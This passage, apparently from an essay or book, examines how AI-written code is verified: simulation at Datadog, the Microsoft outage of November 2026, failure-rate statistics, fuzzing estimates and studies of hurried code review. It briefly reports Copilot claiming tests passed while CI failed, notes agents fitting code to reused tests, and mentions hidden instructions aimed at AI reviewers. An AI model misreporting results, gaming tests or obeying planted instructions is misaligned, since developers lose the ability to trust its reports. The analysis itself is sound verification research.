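Deterministic simulation suits coding agents because an agent can rerun a failure while it looks for the cause. *Closing the verification loop* (Keles, Menon and colleagues) describes two systems that agents built at Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems. One, redis-rust, is a new version of the Redis database. The other, Helix, passes streams of messages between programs. Claude Code built most of Helix, according to Anthropic's *How Datadog built a “universal machine tool” for Claude Code*. People designed the checks, which included deterministic simulation, and the agents revised the code until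 it passed. The team used the most rigorous checks on the parts where a mistake would be serious or hard to reverse.

Datadog says that these checks replaced code review as the main source of correctness. Helix went through millions of simulated runs. redis-rust reached a staging environment similar to production and used 87% less memory after the agents improved it. These figures describe effort and performance, and a staging environment does not serve real customers. The number of runs also doesn't show how many faults remain, as TigerBeetle's experience suggests. In a follow-up, Datadog removed people from the loop in which agents optimise the code.

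Simulation can give good reasons to trust code under the failures it produced and the rules it checked, but somebody still has to choose those failures and rules. Antithesis (2026) claims more than any simulator can support when it says in a press release that developers using its product know they can rely on AI-generated code.

### Trials that touch production

Next, the company runs the new version beside the live one. It sends each live request to both versions, returns only the live version's answers to customers, and compares the two sets of answers. The inputs are real requests, so they reflect current traffic and include the unusual files that customers send.

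Discarding the new version's output is difficult because an importer also sends payment requests and changes a database. If both versions send their payment requests to the real service, the company pays every invoice twice, even without Fault C. The new version's requests must therefore go to a simulated service, and its database changes must go to a separate copy. The network block must also be on, since the invoices are now real and Fault D could steal one. If the new version shares machines with the live system, it can slow that system down by using processor time and memory.

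With the payment requests going to a simulated service, Fault C again depends on the delays that the tester builds in. Only a staged release connects the new importer to the real payment service. Suppose the company processes 2,000 invoices a day, the service answers late once in 1,000 requests, and the company gives the new importer 5% of the invoices for two days. That comes to 200 invoices, and the chance of at least one late answer is

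1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

There is an 82% chance that the trial ends without Fault C occurring. If it occurs, the importer still finishes normally and the error rate stays at zero, so the operators would notice only if they compared the payments with the invoices. The simulated service exposed the same fault in a fraction of a second, so the more realistic trial isn't always the better test.

### Copies that differ from production

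A simulated service behaves the way its builder believes the real one does, even where the builder is wrong. Suppose the payment service's documentation says that it ignores a repeated request for the same invoice, but it actually does so only when the request carries a unique reference, which the importer doesn't send. An agent that builds the simulated service from the documentation will make it ignore the second request. The list will show one payment of 70 and the test for Fault C will pass, but the company will pay 140 in production.

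Comparing the copy with the real service would reveal this mistake. Many payment companies offer a test mode that moves no money, and the tester could send the same request twice there. The team should repeat the comparison from time to time, because the real service can change after the agent copies it.

Made-up data causes similar trouble, especially if the agent that wrote the importer also generates the simulation's invoices. Adding some replayed invoices helps.

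Traffic is especially hard to imitate, because some faults appear only when a system is very busy. A fault of this kind caused one of the largest outages of 2026.

### The Microsoft outage of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, many people lost access to Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft 365 services. According to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, the disruption lasted from 16:20 UTC until 16:10 the next day. Microsoft's final *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the disruption to a hidden defect in Windows that affected the gateway servers, which pass users' requests to the email service.

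The company had introduced the defect in July, in an update that fixed an earlier problem. It had tested the update and released it in stages. According to Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026), which quotes the preliminary report, the release took several weeks to reach all regions and nobody observed any problems. The update then ran worldwide for over three months without causing harm.

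The defect led to lock contention, in which many tasks wait for a resource that only one can use at a time. Constantin (2026) explains in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that Microsoft's load tests had focused on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, while the contention was worse on newer machines with more cores. Testing the weakest machines seems sensible, since they would normally fail first under heavy traffic.

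A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a more powerful machine can perform worse. Suppose each request holds the lock for a millisecond, so a server can handle at most 1,000 requests a second, however many cores it has. Without this limit, each core could handle 150 requests a second.

| Server | Requests per second at full load | Limit set by the lock | Result |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
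| 4 cores | 4 × 150 = 600 | 1,000 | Keeps up |
| 16 cores | 16 × 150 = 2,400 | 1,000 | Falls behind by 1,400 requests every second |

A load test on the smaller server would pass at full load. The larger server would also work well for months if it normally received fewer than 1,000 requests a second.

According to Microsoft's final report, three conditions together exposed the defect. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had moved to the gateways that handled email, and North American traffic was at its peak. The report says the gateways should have coped with this combination. The preliminary report had put the missing capacity at nearly 14% and attributed it to an unrelated issue. If 14% of servers are missing, each remaining server has to carry 1 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 1.16 times its usual load before any traffic arrives from Teams.

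When a server stopped responding, automatic systems moved its traffic to healthy servers, which then failed in the same way. Within two hours, more than 80% of the gateway servers were unresponsive. If all the traffic had gone to the remaining fifth, each server would have received five times its normal load.

In The Straits Times' *Microsoft bug undetected since July triggered worldwide outage* (2026), Charles Lamanna, the executive in charge of Microsoft's workplace software, explains that neither the simulated traffic nor the hardware in the company's labs matched those later found in production. The staged release used real traffic and real hardware, but apparently the three conditions never coincided during it. A longer staged release might have caught the defect, but it would have had to last more than three months. A load test on the newest servers, with some of them switched off and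 another service's traffic added, could have created the same conditions in an afternoon.

Microsoft said on 13 November that the outage was "not related to cyber or AI / agents", according to Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365*. The company had not yet published its analysis, and the claim rests on Microsoft's word. Woodruff (2026) accepts the claim in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* and concedes that nobody can point to a single outage caused by AI-written code, but warns that such code will add to the danger. The case still matters because load tests and staged releases work the same way whoever wrote the change, and an AI-written fix with this defect would have passed them too.

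A staged release also depends on being able to undo the change quickly. Lamanna said that Microsoft's usual methods couldn't quickly remove an update that was several months old. Restarted servers failed again as soon as the waiting traffic reached them. During the outage, engineers had to write a new update that returned the faulty part of Windows to its earlier behaviour.

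## Deciding whether the evidence is enough to release

Suppose the agent has repaired Faults A, B and C. The importer passes every test and has processed 3,000 invoice files without a failure, and nobody knows about Fault D. Someone now has to decide whether to release it. A clean result puts an easily calculated upper limit on how often the program can be failing, though testing can't prove that it has no faults.

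### The limit from a clean result

Let *p* be the chance that the program fails on one run. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is large, a clean result would take a lot of luck. The tester looks for the value of *p* at which the chance of such luck is only 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. If the failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, the tester would have seen at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so statisticians say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming that their operations had no deaths or complications. The rule works for *n* above 30.

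For the importer, the limit is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. That rate would mean 1,000 failures in a million files, or two a day for a company that processes 2,000 invoices a day. For 99% confidence, the numerator is 4.6 instead of 3, which raises the limit to about 0.15%.

The rule is useful for checking claims of a perfect record. Roy (2026), in *The Kitchen Loop*, describes a system in which agents use a product as a customer would and repair whatever breaks, while tests and AI reviewers replace line-by-line human review. It merged at least 1,094 pull requests across two products, and its regression tests found no regressions. That limits the rate to 3/1,094, or about one regression in 365 pull requests. Each product gained roughly 150 pull requests a week, so there could still be a new regression in each product every two or three weeks. The record also covers only regressions those tests could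 detect. Roy wants tests stronger than an agent's own partly because 38 unit tests passed while a feature failed completely.

### When the limit doesn't apply

The calculation counts only the failures that the oracle detects. If the tester ran 3,000 files and checked only for crashes, the calculation puts the crash rate below 0.1%, but the importer's totals could still be wrong on every file.

The runs also have to be independent. If the 3,000 files came from 30 customers who each use one fixed layout, the tester has seen only 30 layouts, and the upper limit on the share of layouts that fail is closer to 3/30, or 10%. Running the same file again usually adds no evidence.

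Repeated attempts are a particular problem with coding agents. A version that fails on 0.1% of files has a 5% chance of processing 3,000 files without a failure. If an agent submits 20 such versions and the team tests each on new files, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. If the team reuses the same files, the agent can also fit its code to them. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) notes that the simple calculation assumes the same chance of failure on every run, and also considers the possibility that developers have tuned a system to pass exactly this kind of test. The remedy is to run the final version once on held-out files.

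The most demanding assumption is that test inputs resemble real ones. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), the tester has to generate each case with the same probability it has in real use. Engineers call this set of probabilities the operational profile. A thousand invented invoices with tidy dates don't meet this condition, but invoices drawn at random from last year's files come much closer.

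Even a perfectly realistic sample can contain few examples of a rare but important case. If one invoice in 1,000 has a refund, 3,000 files include about three. If all three run cleanly, the exact 95% upper limit on the failure rate for refunds is 1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 63%, so the importer could be failing on more than half of all invoices with refunds. The tester should also test refunds separately, with a few thousand files that all contain one.

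Hidden triggers break the assumption completely. Suppose the trigger for Fault D includes a date next year. On the day of the test, the true rate of theft is zero, and three million clean runs would measure it accurately. The rate changes when the date arrives, and testers can't learn that from any sample of this year's invoices. An attacker who knows about a security hole also ignores the operational profile, and can choose to send an input that occurs only once in a billion ordinary files.

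### Estimating what a fuzzer has not yet seen

A fuzzer's inputs look nothing like ordinary invoices, so a fuzzing session that finds no failures can't establish the failure rate for customers. It can still show whether the fuzzer has mostly finished exploring. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) borrows a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species in a forest they haven't yet found. It treats each input as an animal and each kind of behaviour, such as a particular path through the code, as a species.

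If a survey keeps turning up species that it has seen only once, there are probably many more to find. If it has seen every species dozens of times, there are probably few left. The estimate is

chance that the next input shows new behaviour ≈ behaviours seen exactly once ÷ number of inputs

For example, suppose a fuzzer has tried one million inputs and 50 paths have each occurred exactly once. The estimate is 50 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.005%, or about one new path per 20,000 inputs. A new kind of crash would count as new behaviour, but most new behaviour is harmless, so the chance of finding a new crash is lower still.

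Böhme tried this on libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred once, giving an estimated rate of one new path per 142,000 inputs. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 had occurred once, and the estimated rate had fallen to one per 1.3 million. The fuzzer had found no crashes at either point, so without the estimate, the two results would have looked much the same. The time since the last new path, which testers often use instead, can change ten-thousandfold within seconds.

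The estimate covers only inputs that this fuzzer can produce from these starting files. If files are limited to 1,000 characters, for example, the estimate can fall almost to zero while Fault B remains.

There are two known sources of error. The first is that a coverage-guided fuzzer becomes more likely to find a given bug as it runs, because it builds on inputs it has saved (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021, *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*). Earlier inputs are therefore a biased guide to the next one, which is also a reason not to use the 3/*n* rule on such a fuzzer. The second arises when the tester counts lines or branches of code, because one input can reach many of them at once. In an example from *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025), the hundredth input enters a large, unexplored part of a program, leaving 1,021 pieces of code that have run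 exactly once. The estimated probability is then 1,021 ÷ 100, which is more than 10, although a probability cannot exceed 1.

They correct the estimate by counting the inputs that reached something no other input reached. In the example there are three, so the estimate becomes 3 ÷ 100 = 3%. On eight real programs, a tester who waited for the older estimate to fall below a chosen threshold would have wasted about seven times as much time as one who used the corrected estimate.

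### The same estimate for users

*Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the formula to people trying out a program before release. Each report of a user running into a defect takes the place of an input. If 1,000 reports include 12 defects that were each encountered by only one user, the chance that the next report concerns an unknown defect is about 12 ÷ 1,000, or 1.2%. This probability is more useful for a release decision than a count of remaining defects, because ten defects in an obscure menu may affect fewer people than one on the sign-in page.

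The upper bound in the title holds only on average. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects, the estimate was at least as high as the true value in 53% of trials with 25 reports, 57% with 50 and 89% with 100. A company with 50 reports would therefore have been too optimistic in 43% of trials. The formula also gives exactly zero whenever no defect has occurred exactly once, which is far too confident an estimate for a small sample.

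Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas argue that the estimate automatically covers defects hidden behind other defects, because only users who get past the first defect can reach the second. That is correct for the version people tried, but it may not hold after a repair. Suppose the importer rejects every file from one bank, and 200 users report it. Once the agent repairs that fault, those files reach code that nobody has used, and the old reports contain no information about it. The company has to collect new reports after a repair like this.

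### The cost of each further bug

When the estimate is still high, developers can fuzz for longer or on more machines. Böhme and Falk (2020) studied the effect in *Fuzzing*, using more than four years of processor time on almost 300 open-source programs. Twice as many machines find the same bugs in half the time, but finding additional bugs in the same time takes exponentially more machines. If each further bug requires doubling the number of machines, ten further bugs require 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many.

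This happens because the common bugs turn up first. A bug that one input in a million triggers takes about a million inputs to find, and one that is ten times rarer takes about ten million. Böhme and Falk simulated thousands of machines by rescaling the times in their records as if the inputs had arrived faster. They assumed that the machines could share their discoveries without overhead, so real testing would take more resources.

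The result is somewhat reassuring about attackers. In one example, a company fuzzes its software on 2.5 million machines and repairs five bugs. An attacker with the same fuzzer and twice as many machines would have at most about a 15% chance of finding another bug in the same time. However, this protection disappears if the attacker searches differently, as Claude Mythos Preview did with the FFmpeg flaw. A team whose fuzzer has stopped finding anything will usually gain more from a different kind of check than from more machines.

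### How checks combine

Suppose a program has 100 faults. One check finds 60 of them and another finds 50. The number they miss together depends on how much they overlap:

missed = 100 − (60 + 50 − faults that both find)

| Overlap | Both find | At least one finds | Missed |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| The checks are independent | 30 | 80 | 20 |
| The second finds only what the first finds | 50 | 60 | 40 |
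| The smallest possible overlap | 10 | 100 | 0 |

If the checks are independent, the second finds half of the 40 faults that the first missed, leaving 20. If the second finds only faults that the first also finds, running it adds nothing, even though its 50% detection rate looks good on its own.

Real checks tend to fall between these two cases. In the SAFuzz experiment, unit tests caught 48.6% of faulty programs and the fuzzer caught 67.3%. If the two checks had been independent, together they would have missed 0.514 × 0.327 ≈ 17% of the faulty programs, but they actually missed 20.5%. PatchDiff, which compares two fixes for the same problem, overlapped more with ordinary testing, since half of the 22 wrong fixes that its researchers confirmed had already failed the developers' full test suite.

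Two checks overlap heavily when they share a source of mistakes, such as the same inputs, the same misreading of the request or the same language model. Average detection rates can also be misleading, because a check that finds 60% of ordinary faults may find no hidden triggers. Ten checks that all use random customer numbers are barely better than one at finding Fault D.

A team can estimate how many faults remain by having two inspectors examine the same code separately and counting the faults that both find. Ecologists call this method capture–recapture, and software researchers have applied it to code inspection. Suppose one inspector finds 12 faults, another finds 10, and 6 are the same. The second inspector found half of the first's 12 faults, which suggests that the second found about half of all the faults and that the total is about 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20. Together they have found 16,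 so about four remain. If both inspectors tend to notice the same easy faults, the overlap is too large and the estimate is too low.

Every added check also produces false alarms. Two independent checks that each stop 10% of correct changes together stop 1 − 0.9² = 19% of them, so running every check on every change makes little sense.

### Matching the checks to the risk

The 3/*n* rule gives a rough way to compare risks. After *n* clean and realistic runs,

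failures per year < 3/*n* × uses per year

To bring the limit down to one failure a year, *n* has to be three times the number of uses per year. A weekly report has 52 uses a year, so 156 clean runs are enough. The importer handles 2,000 invoices a day, or 730,000 a year, so it would need 2.19 million clean runs. At 0.4 seconds a run, 50 machines could finish in about five hours, but the company would need three years of real invoices, and it would need them again for each new version.

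The company therefore can't get enough evidence about the importer from clean runs alone, so it also has to limit the harm a failure can cause, for example with unique payment references, a cap on payments and the network block. The table shows one reasonable way to divide the work between three AI-written changes.

| | Text on a web page | Internal weekly report | Payment importer |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
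| Likely harm from a fault | A confusing label | A bad decision based on a wrong figure | Lost money or stolen invoices |
| Sandbox, scan and existing tests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New tests | None | Main totals, with answers from someone who knows the data | The same, plus held-out and property-based tests |
| Comparison with the old version | A look at the page | A replay of past reports | A replay of real invoices, with every difference explained |
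| Fuzzing | No | Only if outsiders supply the data | Yes, up to the largest expected file |
| Attack tests | No | Whether the wrong people can open it | Yes |
| Simulated delays and breakdowns | No | No | Yes |
| Reading by a person | A glance at the edit | The formulas | Payment code, network code and every line that no test runs |
| Release | All at once | All at once, with the old report available | In stages, comparing payments with invoices |

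A change's category should depend on what it modifies, because its description may be wrong. CI can check that a change described as text-only edits only display-text files, and move it to a stricter category if it edits anything else.

Official guidance sets a minimum that is broader than the first column. In October 2021, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software*, also known as NIST IR 8397. It recommends eleven techniques:

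- thinking through possible attacks on the design (threat modelling)
- automated testing
- scanning the source code for common bugs
- searching for passwords and keys left in the code
- turning on the protections built into languages and compilers
- tests based on the specification
- tests based on the structure of the code
- tests for bugs that have occurred before
- fuzzing
- scanning web applications, where there are any
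- checking the packages and services that the program includes

NIST wrote the list for whole programs, so a company might reasonably apply it to its whole website instead of fuzzing every new label. For the importer, the list covers most of the third column, but it doesn't include simulated breakdowns or a staged release. None of the eleven techniques consists of a person reading the code. NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework* of 2022 lets each organisation choose whether to have people examine the source code, use tools, or do both. Neither document sets a failure rate below which software is good enough to release.

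### Whether tests can replace reading the code

Some programmers think reading AI-written code is no longer worth the time. In the July 2026 post that Seemann quotes, Robert C. Martin said he could benefit from his agents' speed only by not reading their code. He said that unit tests, tests written as user scenarios, coverage measurements, mutation testing and other constraints gave him "very high confidence" in the result, although he has since backed away from that set-up.

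His confidence may well have been justified for ordinary faults, but a long list of constraints can contain few independent checks. Coverage and mutation testing, for example, measure how thorough the tests are but don't provide another way to determine the right answers. If every test assumed that refunds come as negative numbers, the faulty importer would pass all of them.

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) proposes that agents review other agents' code, with test coverage and security scans as further gates. People would still approve high-risk changes, new designs and code for which the law holds a named person responsible. Developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15% of their working hours on review, and Monperrus cites research at Microsoft which concluded that review rarely finds deep errors in logic. He argues that people approve an agent's code because it looks right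 and the tests pass, and that reviewers can't keep up as agents write more.

The essay assembles existing evidence and adds no new experiment. Its main economic argument is that human review is worth less as agents find more faults. That argument depends on how many faults people find that the other checks miss. Suppose two automatic checks have left 20 of 100 faults undetected. A person who finds eight of those 20 is a better addition than an AI reviewer that finds two, even if the AI reviewer can find 70 of the original 100 and the person only 15. A company can't tell from overall detection rates which reviewer would add more, so it would have to measure this on its own past faults.

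Monperrus concedes that a model reviewing code may share the blind spots of the model that wrote it if both come from the same family, and that an attacker could hide instructions to the reviewer in the code. He suggests using several different models and requiring them to agree. The experiments on independently written programs only partly support this, because even programs from different models shared some failures.

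In *AI demands more engineering discipline. Not less*, Majors (2026) denies telling anyone to abandon review now, but expects automatic checking to improve as quickly as AI-written code did. She also thinks engineers have relied too much on reading code and too little on watching how the system behaves in production. Production has one statistical advantage, because its inputs match real use exactly. But the failures are real too, so it suits faults that the company can notice and undo quickly.

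Livshits is much more pessimistic about security, because the holes that matter most lie behind long chains of unusual conditions. Defenders have to avoid damaging their own systems and stop when the budget runs out, while a real attacker can concentrate on one target indefinitely. Next year's models may also break code that withstands today's.

The statistics support him, because the 3/*n* rule gives no protection against someone who chooses the input, and the cost law protects only against an attacker using the same method. But he isn't arguing for human review, since people also miss rare conditions, and he expects busy developers to accept whatever the AI proposes. He would rather build strict rules into code generation so that a model can't produce certain kinds of security hole. The importer's network block is a similar rule.

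Seemann takes a position between the two sides. He describes software engineering as making falsifiable predictions about a program, and he thinks the most common mistake is failing to write a test. A missing test leaves part of the program's behaviour undefined, often without anyone noticing. Still, he sees no inherent barrier to a process run entirely by AI, which would only have to be better than the human one, though he doesn't claim that it already is.

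It is reasonable to require that an AI process cause serious failures no more often than people do, but this is hard to demonstrate when such failures are rare. If people's changes cause a serious failure once in 1,000 releases, an AI process would need 3,000 releases without one to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse. If the human rate is one in 100,000, it would need 300,000. Few companies release that many changes before they switch to a new model, and results from the old model may not apply to the new one.

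Even a process that works better than people will sometimes fail, and someone will have to be held responsible. Seemann imagines a judge telling a programmer that the court can't send a language model to prison but can sentence the person who approved the release. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* examines the same problem at StrongDM, where people neither write nor review the code. If its security software fails, the people who designed the process, the company that sold the product and the provider of the model could all be blamed. No industry standard defines a sufficient satisfaction score, so customers can't judge whether the company tested enough. Vendors still disclaim responsibility in standard contracts, using the same wording as when people read every line of code.

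The article also warns that when AI both writes and judges the code, the two may share blind spots, which is the harmful kind of overlap described above. It overstates the problem when it suggests that nobody can trace the decisions, because it also describes people designing the specifications and choosing the test scenarios. A company can require one of those people to sign the release, along with a record of the exact version, the checks it passed and the lines that nobody tested or read.

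For the importer, that record would include the 3,000 clean files. The person signing would be accepting that, based on those files alone, the importer could still mishandle up to 730 invoices a year.

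## Why reviewers skip the checks, and what makes skipping harder

The person who signs a release relies on a record of the checks the change passed. But people sometimes skip checks, especially when many changes are waiting and each one looks fine.

### Who merges without checks

Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026), in *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, studied 9,427 closed pull requests that developers had made with four coding agents in public GitHub projects, using data up to 1 August 2025. They scored developers by the share of a project's pull requests they had written or reviewed, and called roughly the top fifth "core" and the rest "peripheral". Peripheral developers merged agents' pull requests without running any automatic checks 19.1% of the time, compared with 11.2% for core developers.

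Some developers ran the checks and merged despite failures. In one project, Copilot reported that all tests were passing while CI was still failing. After several more attempts, the developer accepted the change with two checks still failing. That may be reasonable if the failures are unrelated to the change, but the researchers couldn't distinguish such cases from careless ones.

The score measures a person's standing in one project. An engineer with 20 years of experience who rarely contributes to that project counts as peripheral, so the study doesn't show that undisciplined people skip checks. Part of the gap may not reflect anyone's choice, because some projects run CI only on changes headed for the main branch (the project's official version), and core developers' changes went there much more often.

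*Vibe Coding in Practice* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2025) examines a looser way of working, in which people describe what they want to an AI and accept the code largely unread. The researchers found 132 statements about checking the code in 101 blog posts, articles and other practitioner sources. Of these, 48 (36%) described skipping checks, 38 testing or editing by hand, and 24 trusting the result. One source can supply several statements, so this doesn't mean that 36% of developers skip checks. The selection also pushed the figure up, because the researchers looked for accounts of minimal testing and left out experienced developers who had checked their code carefully.

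Merging without review may have become less common since then. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that in mid-2025 more than half of merged agent-written pull requests in their sample had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, much the same as for human-written ones. But the researchers warn that such results depend on definitions. In 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, only the developer who had started the agent examined the code. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if that developer counts as a reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author.

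Agarwal and colleagues also cite a contrary study by Yu and colleagues, which found that individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Both findings could be right if projects became stricter while the people who reviewed the most agent code got used to it.

None of these studies measured how often teams skip fuzzing or a simulated deployment. CI usually starts automatically once set up, but a person often has to prepare and start a fuzzing session, so people probably skip fuzzing more often than CI. This is a guess.

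### Too many changes and too little time

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports an August and September 2026 survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 202 who answered the question, 140 (69%) agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents' code. Half of the respondents said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Only 38% relied on automated tests or CI when reviewing an agent's code, so for many of them reading was still the main check. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, and the researchers don't claim that the sample represents developers in general.

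Reviewers also feel pressure from people waiting for their reviews. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large, unnamed software company (three of the four authors work at Microsoft). In the survey, 41% felt pressure to review faster at least half the time. This pressure had become more common since AI began writing code, according to 42%, while 13% said it had become less common. One interviewee said of colleagues in a rush that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Another mentioned an expectation to merge three pull requests a week, a target that doesn't reward time spent reviewing other people's code.

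About a third of respondents (35%) said that at least half the time, they reviewed code less thoroughly than they wanted to. Almost half (47%) said this happened more often than before AI, and 19% said less often. Oversized pull requests had also become more common for 60% of respondents.

Respondents who had used AI to review code reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with reviews than those who hadn't, probably because people with long queues were more likely to use it. Most of those who had used it still thought it had made their own reviews faster and better.

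Hurried review was a problem before coding agents existed. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) covers 102 papers. One of them surveyed 226 people from companies in several countries, and 75% named time pressure as an obstacle to software review, the most common answer.

### Code that looks finished

AI-written code usually has sensible names, tidy formatting and a confident description, so reviewers see few of the signs that used to reveal hasty work. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% of respondents found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code. Newman and colleagues interviewed an engineer who described an AI-written fix to a mail program. The fix solved the reported problem but broke the way people view their mail almost all of the time, and the team noticed only after merging it.

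Reviewers could once save time by trusting colleagues with a good record. One interviewee said that every pull request now needs as much scrutiny as an intern's, because nobody can tell how closely its author looked at the code.

Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, tested whether people judge AI-written code better when they can easily see what it does. They gave 17 programmers, most of them students, two Python tasks. Each task came with five AI-written solutions and a ten-minute limit. Eight participants used an editor that displayed the program's values beside each line and updated them after every edit. The other nine had to run the code and add print statements to see what happened inside it.

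In one task, the program had to find the most common pair of neighbouring letters in a text and, if there was a tie, return the pair that came first in the alphabet. None of the five solutions was fully correct. Three of the nine people without the display submitted a program that handled ties wrongly and believed it was right. One had never run it, and another had trusted a comment in the code about resolving ties alphabetically, which the code below it didn't do. Five of the eight people with the display noticed the tie by looking at the intermediate values, and none of the eight submitted a wrong program without realising it.

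On the second task, three people without the display made the opposite mistake. They ran out of time before working out which solutions to trust, although two of the five were correct. That makes six failures without the display and none with it. However, the groups were very small and the difference was not statistically significant on either task (*p* = 0.206), so the experiment is weak evidence that showing run-time values reduces misplaced trust. The result fits earlier studies cited by Ferdowsi and colleagues, in which programmers read AI-written code more often than they ran it, because running it took longer and interrupted their work.

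### False alarms and set-up time

People stop paying attention to a check that is usually wrong. One engineer Newman and colleagues interviewed called the first versions of the company's review bot "super noisy" and expected coworkers to ignore it as a result. In the survey, 42% said that AI reviewers made trivial complaints at least half the time. For inaccurate complaints the figure was 35%, and for seeing AI comments that the author hadn't engaged with, it was 45%. Even at Meta, which filtered its alarms carefully, about four out of five messages to engineers were false alarms.

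The time it takes to set up a check can put people off before it has raised any alarms. Lyu and colleagues needed 8 to 12 hours to prepare each new library for earlier AI fuzzing tools. To test the importer for Fault C, somebody has to build a simulated payment service that responds late. A reviewer with ten changes waiting is unlikely to build one for a single change.

### What a check is worth to the reviewer

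A reviewer can have sensible reasons to skip a useful check. Suppose a check takes the reviewer 40 minutes and has a 2% chance of catching a fault. If the fault got through, the organisation would lose 100 hours to repairs, apologies and lost work, but the reviewer would lose only two hours because other people would do most of the repairs.

| | Organisation | Reviewer |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Average saving from the check | 0.02 × 100 hours = 2 hours | 0.02 × 2 hours = 2.4 minutes |
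| Time the check takes | 40 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Average gain or loss | Gains 1 hour 20 minutes | Loses 37.6 minutes |
| Chance of catching a fault at which the check breaks even | 0.67% | 33% |

Any check with a 0.67% to 33% chance of finding a problem is worth the organisation's time but not the reviewer's. Most useful checks on an ordinary change probably fall in that range.

Reviewers won't quickly learn from experience to stop skipping the check, either. Someone who skips it 34 times has about an even chance (0.98³⁴ ≈ 50%) of never letting through a fault that it would have caught. In that case, the reviewer has saved 40 minutes each time and seen nothing go wrong.

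False alarms can cancel even the small time saving. At Meta's ratio of roughly four false alarms to each real fault, this check would raise a false alarm in 8% of runs. If ruling one out takes 30 minutes, false alarms add an average of 0.08 × 30 = 2.4 minutes per run, exactly the time the reviewer would otherwise save. If it takes five minutes, they add an average of 24 seconds.

The calculation leaves out professional pride and the fear of blame. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 46% of respondents worried about being held responsible for code that they didn't fully understand or that no longer felt like theirs, so the reviewer's loss may well be equivalent to more than two hours. But it would have to reach 33 hours before the 40-minute check was worth the reviewer's time.

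An organisation can cut the reviewer's part of the check to less than 2.4 minutes, which requires a machine to do nearly all the work. Stripe's linters, for example, start automatically and finish in under five seconds. The organisation can also stop leaving the decision to the reviewer, or treat checking as part of the job and allow time for it, whereas telling people to be more careful doesn't change any of the numbers in the table.

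### Evidence that haste may do little harm

In an experiment on manual testing described by Kuutila and colleagues, testers under time pressure found fewer defects but more per hour. The experimenters estimated that several hurried testers working separately could have found 71% more defects than unhurried ones with the same total effort, or about the same number with 59% less. Someone would then have had to sort out the duplicate reports. In a second experiment, on reviewing requirements, people under pressure again found more defects per hour. They found slightly fewer in total, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

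These results support giving several people a short time with a risky change rather than one person a long time, provided they work independently. They don't support skipping a check, because everyone in both experiments did the check. Defects per hour also favors short sessions, since people tend to find the easy defects first. Someone with ten minutes might notice the importer's wrong total but never consider what happens when the payment service responds late.

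*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, but the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. Newman and colleagues report that AI review largely replaced human review at what appears to be the same firm.

This is encouraging, because widespread careless merging ought to have raised the share of changes that were reversed. But if that share stays constant while the number of changes doubles, the number of reversals doubles too. At 2%, for example, it rises from 20 in 1,000 changes to 40 in 2,000. The measure also counts only faults that somebody noticed and fixed by undoing the change. Developers often fix a fault with another change instead, and nobody would reverse Fault D until the theft was discovered.

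In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 40% of respondents said evidence of testing was missing at least half the time. Reassuringly, though, 34% said this had become less frequent since AI began writing code, the same share as said it had become more frequent.

### The remedies that developers favour

Little research has tested remedies directly. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 266 sources published up to September 2026 and still listed the evaluation of safeguards as future work. Newman and colleagues asked developers which strategies they had used or seen others use, and which two had helped the most.

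| Strategy | Used or seen | Among the two most helpful |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Authors review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain what the change is for | 36% | 26% |
| Managers encourage or reward review | 27% | 16% |
| A change must be ready, for example with a passing build, before anyone reviews it | 41% | 15% |
| The system blocks changes above a certain size | 18% | 11% |
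| Meetings or messages about review culture | 22% | 3% |

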